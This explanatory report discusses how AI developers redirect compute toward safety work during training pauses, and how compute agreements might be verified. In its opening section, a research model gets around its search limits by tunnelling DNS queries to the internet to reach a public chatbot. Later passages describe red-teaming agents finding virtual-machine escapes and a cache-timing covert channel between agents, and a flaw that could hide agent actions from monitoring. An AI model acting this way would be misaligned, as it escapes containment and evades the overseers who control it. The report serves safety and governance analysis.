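The second pause began with a much smaller incident. On 20 September, a research model in training was given the task of identifying a blog post's author from a set of clues. Its search tool didn't help, so it tried another way. It found that the Domain Name System (DNS) server in its environment, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, was passing queries to the internet, and it used these queries to question a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). But the run didn't stop automatically as planned, and staff had to cancel it about two and a half hours later.

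OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, but decided not to resume training the model it had paused. During the pause, teams of agents running on its best cybersecurity models tried to break out of copies of its research environments. OpenAI spent a "vast amount of computing power" on this, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including ways to escape from virtual machines, the simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one. They also found that agents could pass messages to each other by changing what was in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

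Of the two pauses, this one gives clearer evidence that OpenAI used accelerators for safety work. Red-teaming with agents needs a lot of inference, and OpenAI did it while its frontier training was stopped. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying afterwards that it had "reserved substantial compute for continuous red-teaming". OpenAI also made this testing part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

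OpenAI has not given a figure for either "vast" or "substantial". If the pause freed 100,000 GPUs for 11 days, it freed 26.4 million GPU-hours, and the red-teaming could have used most of them or a small fraction.

The pause also shows how stopping a company's training can stop its safety research. OpenAI said that on 1 October it resumed both RL and "internal inference of our frontier models", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Evaluations and much automated alignment research consist of running inference. Unless OpenAI exempted this work, as it evidently did for red-teaming, the researchers doing it couldn't use its newest models for 11 days, however many accelerators were idle.

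METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

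### Anthropic's paused environments

Anthropic also paused some of its RL environments in 2026. A developer that withdraws its riskiest environments can keep training in the others, so this kind of pause changes what the model learns but needn't leave any accelerators idle.

| Episode | Documented about chips | Documented about staff | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 3 million GPU-hours on the investigation; extra inference for monitoring | Substantial engineering work on security | Accelerators freed by the pause, and what they ran instead |
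| OpenAI, September | "Substantial" compute reserved for red-teaming | Repairs to containment and software | GPU-hours of red-teaming, and whether they came from paused training |
| Anthropic, paused environments | No amount | No amount | Whether any accelerators changed use |

Gan asked whether compute for safety would come from customers or from research that makes models more capable. In its two pauses, OpenAI stopped research but kept serving its customers. It released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. OpenAI gave up some revenue by holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as it mentions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but this delayed a new product and didn't take compute away from existing ones.

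Customers also pay for safety compute when monitoring is part of the service. For the public release of Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all inference in which the model uses tools, "with significant compute cost". Unlike the cost of a pause, this cost grows with sales and continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the policy.

### Secured environments as a bottleneck

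OpenAI had put safety and alignment work first in the queue, but Astra workloads were still waiting in mid-August. They had accelerators to run on, as far as anyone can tell, but no safe place to run.

OpenAI's secured environment combines sandboxes that restrict what a model is allowed to do, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and a network barrier that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Inside it, the company has built what it calls an offline world, a stored and indexed copy of part of the web where models can still practise searching and using applications. Models there can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has approved.

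The tools and environments used to train AI models take a long time to build. Many people had asked why OpenAI didn't simply unplug its models. An anonymous security engineer at the company replied that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building and changing the environments, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

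Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams to wherever the data centres were, such as "in Iowa". He doubted that the extra safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI avoided the move by leaving some connections open so that staff could run and monitor experiments remotely. After the Hugging Face incident, the company kept a few services connected for measurements, logs and user identity checks, and its red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them.

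Securing an environment adds to the switching time, *t*. If a cluster is 80 percent as productive as a purpose-built one but takes ten days to secure, it does only 23 percent as much work in a 14-day pause. For the workloads still waiting on 18 August, *t* was longer than the two-week pause, so none of them ran during it.

This bottleneck doesn't hold up all safety work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's strictest rules covered Astra and work on cybersecurity. Training autoencoders on an older model or fine-tuning a small one needs much less protection. To use free accelerators straight away, a company could have given them to these projects first, while engineers prepared environments for the more dangerous evaluations. OpenAI has not said whether it did this.

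The delay should also be shorter next time, because the company has already designed the layers and filled the offline world. But that depends on how quickly the models improve, since a model that is better at finding flaws may need stronger containment than the existing environment provides.

### Compute for outside researchers

Companies have given outside safety researchers small amounts of compute, mostly as money or credit. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research related to superalignment. The grants included a one-year fellowship for graduate students worth $150,000, half of it for compute and other research costs. If a student spent all of that $75,000 on H100s at November 2026 rental prices, it would pay for about 25,000 GPU-hours, enough for most of the smaller interpretability studies described earlier but not for a project the size of Gemma Scope.

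Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers offered about $15,000 a month for compute in 2025, enough to rent seven H100s continuously at the same rates. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a fund for alignment research, and Amazon's cloud business offered it up to £5 million in computing credits. At market prices, that would buy about 2.2 million H100-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 GPUs provides in 22 hours. It would buy somewhat less at Amazon's own prices.

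A separate US programme, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, gives academics access to computers and models. OpenAI offered it up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Such credits let researchers send questions to a finished model, but much interpretability and alignment research requires looking at a model's internal calculations or retraining it without restriction, which the credits don't allow.

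Government institutes have had access to companies' models and systems, which is harder to buy than compute. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. The centre's staff later found two new security flaws in it. By combining these with a technique for hijacking the agent, they could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI describes the partnership in terms of access to models and systems rather than accelerators. The work depended on the skill of a small team, and many more GPUs would probably have added little.

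So far, outsiders have mostly had either a little compute of their own or temporary access to a company's models. A redirected cluster could provide both compute and model access if its owner let outside researchers run their own experiments on the newest models in a secured environment. The company would then have to build environments for these researchers, and in August it was struggling to build enough for its own staff.

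### When risk is plain and when it isn't

One argument for trusting companies to redirect compute is how quickly OpenAI acted in 2026. It assigned thousands of GPUs to the Hugging Face investigation within weeks, delayed its largest run, and paused training again after an incident that did little apparent harm. It has since made security testing a condition of further training. Few of these steps earned money, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

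The Superalignment pledge supports a more sceptical view, that safety research gets only the compute that commercial work leaves over. The team had a public promise of compute and one of OpenAI's founders as a leader, but by most accounts it couldn't get the GPUs it asked for. The compute in the investigation was also cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. At market rents it was worth between $9 million and $29 million, which is what OpenAI plans to spend on compute every two to five hours in 2026.

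These views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between kinds of safety work. In 2026, OpenAI moved compute to investigation, monitoring and containment after its own agents had broken into another company's systems. It couldn't safely resume training without that work, so the work served both its commercial and safety interests. The Superalignment team, however, was studying models that didn't exist yet, and turning down its requests didn't hurt OpenAI's business that quarter. There is good evidence that a frontier company will redirect accelerators to get its training running again, but much less that it will do so for research whose results it may not need for years.

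The disclosures of autumn 2026 don't change that. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, is about containment, and the compute the company has reserved since then is also for containment. In August, OpenAI said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gave no amount. A company could remove much of the doubt by publishing the GPU-hours it uses each quarter for alignment research, interpretability, monitoring and security, since it already has to record which jobs its accelerators run. Outsiders would still need a way to check the categories, but they could at least see whether the research share rose during a pause and how it changed afterwards.

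## Whether redirected compute stays redirected

A company that publishes its GPU-hours every quarter could still move the chips back to capability research the day after each report. OpenAI itself decided when its 2026 pauses would end. A rival or a foreign government would want more assurance before stopping its own training.

### The commitment problem

A cluster that is easy to move to safety work is also easy to move back to training. If an owner could switch its H100s back within an hour, rivals have little reason to rely on its promise to stop training.

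Equipment that is hard to convert limits its owner's options, but this reassures a rival who wants the owner's plans to stay the same. A Bitcoin mining chip is useless for safety research, but its owner can't secretly train a model on it either. A chip with one model wired into its circuits could serve as a simple monitor for years, and nobody could use it to train another model. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the things governments should start developing early in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Such chips would constrain their owner only if they couldn't be used for training, and some chips sold for inference today probably can be.

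How much assurance a country needs depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a simple model of two countries that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a country that builds it first faces a 50 percent chance of human extinction and otherwise shapes the world as it likes. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent. If both hold back, the chance is 10 percent and neither dominates. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game where each player does best to cooperate if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player gains by defecting whatever the other does.

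Adding invented values to Carlsmith's probabilities shows how confident a country would have to be in its rival's restraint before holding back. Suppose it values a world it dominates at 100 points, a shared one at 75, a world its rival dominates at 50, and extinction at 0. Rushing is worth 50 points if the country expects to finish first. Holding back is worth 67.5 points if the rival also holds back, but only 20 if the rival rushes. The country should therefore hold back only if it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will too. Inspectors could help provide that confidence, but they couldn't help with a government that doesn't believe in the risk, which Carlsmith points out might rush whatever anyone else did.

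### Splitting a cluster into small groups

Owners could limit what a cluster can be used for by changing its network. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into pods of 128 chips. Chips within a pod would keep their fast links, but the links between pods would carry only about 1 megabit a second. The cluster could still serve models, because answers contain little data. Large training runs would be very slow, because the pods would have to exchange gradients, the corrections to a model's weights.

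For example, suppose each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 4 bytes. The whole pod then sends:

128 × 1,000 × 4 = 512,000 bytes a second, or about 0.5 megabytes

A link of that speed could carry all the pod's answers. The gradient of a model with 1 trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending it once over the same link would take about 45 days. A normal training run exchanges gradients at every step, often every few seconds.

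| Data | Size | Time at 0.5 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of 1 million tokens | 4 megabytes | 8 seconds |
| Weights of a model with 8 billion weights | 16 gigabytes | 9 hours |
| Gradient of a model with 1 trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 45 days |
| Full training checkpoint of the same model | 16 terabytes | About a year |

Scher and Thiergart base their calculation on Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights. Ordinary training would need 131 gigabytes a second in each direction between pods, while inference would need about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which is lower than the one in the example because they assume fewer tokens per chip and about two bytes per token.

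Training methods that need less communication weaken the limit, and so does RL, which is mostly inference, but the largest decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code, data or weights. They would look at the cables, install cameras and monitor a physical switch on the networking equipment. They might also have to enclose each pod in a metal cage to block hidden radio links. MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, also published *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, which describes experiments on real accelerators in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. Another group, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual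 server trays.

The limit would allow some kinds of safety research and prevent others. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, so it could evaluate a model with 1 trillion weights, run a monitor that reads transcripts, or fine-tune thousands of small models. It couldn't retrain the large model by the usual methods, which need 16 terabytes. Interpretability researchers who read stored activations at 500 megabytes a second would need disks inside the pod, since the outside link would be about 1,000 times too slow. A verification cluster that re-runs other companies' training couldn't work under the limit, because loading one checkpoint would take a year. Commercial customers would also lose some services, such as video generation.

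Even ordinary inference would need an exception to Scher and Thiergart's limit. Loading the Llama model into memory would take about 75 days under the limit, so they suggest allowing occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would then have to make sure that owners used these transfers only to load approved models.

The switch that allows fast loading also makes the limit easy to abandon. Scher and Thiergart see this flexibility as useful if large training runs become safe, but they concede that it would also make it easy for a government to break the agreement after a change of policy, as when the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran. The limit mainly provides warning. If an owner needed two weeks to reconnect the 782 pods in a cluster of 100,000 chips and the cameras showed the work on the first day, other countries would have nearly two weeks to respond,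 compared with almost no time if the owner only had to turn a switch. Removing the fast equipment between pods and storing it elsewhere under guard would make reconnection take longer.

### Continuous inspection

Inspectors could instead leave the network alone and watch what the cluster does. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes doing this with taps on the network cables and random re-runs of the recorded work. The argument for this approach is that it adds little overhead and lets inspectors use the same equipment to enforce many rules, such as allowing only inference or only approved models. The owner keeps the cluster's full performance and can use it for any permitted safety work.

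Inspectors don't have to catch a violation immediately. If they have a 10 percent chance of noticing a forbidden run each day, and each day's checks are independent, they have a 96 percent chance of noticing it within 30 days. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives about 100 days as the length of a typical frontier training run, so other countries would usually have more than two months left to act. For a run as short as Beam's 22-day pretraining, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of noticing before it finished, possibly with only a few days to spare.

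Inspectors also need rules about what the cluster may do. Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to record a cluster's traffic but don't address what those rules should be. The rules are hard to set for safety research because reinforcement learning for honesty overlaps with capability work. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to examine the training tasks and how the software scores them, which companies regard as trade secrets.

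### Classifying workloads

A less intrusive approach is to infer the type of work from measurements such as power draw and memory use. Proponents like it because it doesn't reveal a company's models or data and needs little new equipment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested it with readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide. In each of five rounds, they tried to disguise training, then improved their classifier. The tests covered 20 families of disguise on nine GPU models. The final classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but did much worse on the hardest disguised cases.

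A classifier with 98.2 percent overall accuracy would still make many mistakes on a large cluster. If it was wrong equally often about permitted and forbidden workloads, inspectors who classified 10,000 workloads a day would have about 180 wrong results to sort out daily. They would also need readings they could trust, since the GPU's owner controls the machine that reports them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, are working on ways to measure a GPU's use without relying on trusted firmware.

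Scher and Thiergart suggest making the classifier's task easier by giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would record how the chips behave during approved workloads, then leave and check that later readings stay close to those patterns. This would suit a company that serves the same few models for months, but it would work poorly for safety researchers, who change their experiments constantly, because inspectors would have to return for each new kind of experiment.

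Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could also detect customers who split a large training run into smaller jobs. Their method assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they share reports on large jobs. Much of the necessary data already exists, but the companies only partly share it. Seferis and Fist support their conclusion mainly by working through possible scenarios.

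Seferis and Fist's definition of success also fits a pause poorly. They count a method as effective if it delays a secret model by three years or more, because the best public models will have overtaken it by then. During a pause, public models wouldn't advance, so a secret model delayed by three years could still be the most capable in the world.

### Licences built into chips

With inspection and classification, a cluster keeps running until somebody intervenes, whereas a chip with a built-in licence stops unless a regulator renews it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues include such licences in a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", along with built-in caps on the number of operations, fixed sets of chips that can't join larger clusters, a global register of chips and limits on production. They argue that preventing the training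 of a dangerous model is safer than detecting the model afterwards.

The licence would have to last only a short time. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach that ceiling in about three days. If a government broke an agreement just after renewing 30-day licences, the cluster could carry out roughly ten times the permitted training before the chips stopped. Capping the number of operations under each licence could reduce that amount, but it would also limit how many safety tests the cluster could run.

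*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more adaptable device, a secure processor that would issue signed receipts for a chip's work. Outsiders could use the receipts to confirm that a company hadn't carried out forbidden training, or that it had applied a promised monitoring system to a model in use. The second use would let them check part of a commitment to use compute for safety.

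None of this would work on today's chips without modification. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years. They estimated two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to replace most of the old ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms aren't ready either. Whoever issued the licences would also have great power over everyone else's AI. Carlsmith considers this kind of concentrated power one of the main ways international restraint could do more harm than good.

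### Gathering chips in monitored sites

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would track an estimated 98.5 percent of AI chips and move them to licensed "whitesites" that the other country's auditors could inspect. The necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. Keeping the chips together would give auditors fewer buildings to guard and make it harder for an owner to change a cluster's use unnoticed. The chips could keep serving customers and safety researchers.

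The remaining 1.5 percent could still be a lot of hardware. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as an H100, 300,000 would be outside the system, three times as many as in the 100,000-GPU cluster. They would pose little danger if they were scattered among many small owners, but one government might hold most of them.

Moving chips also wastes the parts of a cluster that are tied to its site. The owner of 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts of power and suitable cooling at the new location, and would lose months of rent if these weren't ready. Licensing existing data centres would avoid much of this cost, but owners might refuse to license them, just as they might refuse to move their chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the United States as if a president could simply reorganise private data centres,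 when Congress controls the money and courts decide property disputes.

A government could start with a simpler limit on how companies divide their compute. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests such limits, for example 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 74 percent of its compute for research and development in 2024, so that split would have been a drastic change. It would also have moved compute to customers instead of safety research, unless safety had a protected share within the 20 percent.

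### Switching chips off or destroying them

A chip without power can't train anything, and inspectors can use a power meter and a camera to confirm that a site is off. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that could shut down automatically or by remote command when a cluster exceeds its limit. The case for switching clusters off is strongest when nobody can agree on which workloads are safe, because inspectors don't have to judge workloads if the chips are off.

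Shutting the chips down is an expensive way to stop training. At November 2026 prices, the owner of 100,000 H100s would forgo about $2.6 billion in rent over a year and save less than $100 million in electricity. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its value. That estimate is lower partly because a late site can still earn much of its income afterwards, while installed chips age whether or not they are running. A shutdown would also end the safety research running on those chips, and the owner could turn them back on as easily as it turned them off.

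Destroying the chips would be a far stronger commitment, because replacing 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion at the price assumed earlier and could take many months during a shortage. But the owner could no longer use the chips for anything, including safety research and any training that became safe.

Governments could instead keep the chips running and threaten to destroy them if someone broke the agreement. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls Plan A's approach "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith notes that countries could agree to make their data centres easy to attack if cooperation failed. This would remove the advantage of a fast return to training while keeping the chips available for other work, but a false alarm or a deliberate attack could start a war. Carlsmith thinks a similar proposal, in which countries restrain each other's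 AI projects by sabotage, looks "dangerously unstable", partly because it would fail once a country learned to defend itself.

### The overhang dispute

Some critics of a pause argue that keeping chips running, and buying more of them, would make later progress more sudden. While training is restricted, unused potential builds up, which is called an overhang. The first training run after a pause could use all the available chips and any better methods developed during the pause, so the new model might be far more capable than the last one people had tested.

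Suppose the computing power of the available chips grows by a factor *h* each year, and better software multiplies what developers can achieve with each chip by a factor *s*. After a pause of *T* years, the potential size of a training run has grown by:

(*h* × *s*)ᵀ

If *h* is 2 and *s* is 3, both invented figures, a two-year pause leads to a 36-fold jump. If nobody buys chips during the pause but software improves as before, the jump is still ninefold.

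Without a pause, developers would have reached the same 36-fold increase in those two years, but through a series of intermediate models that they and everyone else could have studied. The overhang argument is therefore about how suddenly capabilities arrive. A regulator that still controlled the chips could reduce the jump by allowing only a small increase at a time after the pause. Carlsmith prefers this kind of restraint, with safety requirements at every new level, to a single pause followed by a renewed race.

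A common reply is that companies unable to train new models would order fewer chips. Manufacturers would then invest less in factories and new designs, so *h* would shrink. Critics answer that customers would still want existing models, and that inference would use the chips that training no longer needed.

How much demand for chips fell would depend on what the pause covered. Final training runs made up about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so a pause on those alone would hardly have changed how many chips the company wanted. A ban on all research and development would have removed much of its reason to buy chips, at least until inference grew.

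The 2026 market suggests that inference could use much of the compute no longer used for training. Rents rose even for old chips, and when SpaceX no longer needed Colossus 1 for training, it rented the cluster to a company that wanted it for serving customers. If a general pause lowered rents, the lower prices would also attract new customers. Chips used for inference would still add to the overhang, because their owners could move them back to training. The owners would give up rent and perhaps break contracts, which might delay the return to training but wouldn't prevent it.

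Evidence from other industries is thin. AI Impacts, a research group, concluded that other technologies had not shown an overhang. A reader of its post replied that many technologies advance only as fast as research on them, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. That objection is reasonable, since few other industries can repurpose equipment so quickly. The aerospace plant that kept its underused machines for almost a decade suggests that owners may hold on to capacity when demand falls.

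Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a stronger version of the overhang argument, in which software matters as much as chips. Under Plan A, more and more companies and countries in the 2030s would have enough compute and knowledge to improve AI very quickly. A company or country that broke the agreement could use all the banned software techniques at once, and Forethought thinks a secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. Others who feared such a project would be tempted to move first. If Forethought is right about the speed, most of the safeguards described here would give too little warning, since even good inspectors might need weeks to notice a forbidden run.

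Redirected clusters could add to this problem because they would keep chips, engineers and power supplies ready for training. Automated alignment research would also leave companies with agents they could also use to improve capabilities. Limits on chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would slow hardware growth but not software progress, and would leave less compute for safety research and customers.

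How much this matters depends heavily on the length of the pause. At the growth rates in the example, the potential size of a training run would grow by a factor of about 1.6 during a 90-day pause and 36 during a two-year pause. It would have grown by about 6 percent during OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026, so that pause offers no useful evidence about what would happen after a long one.
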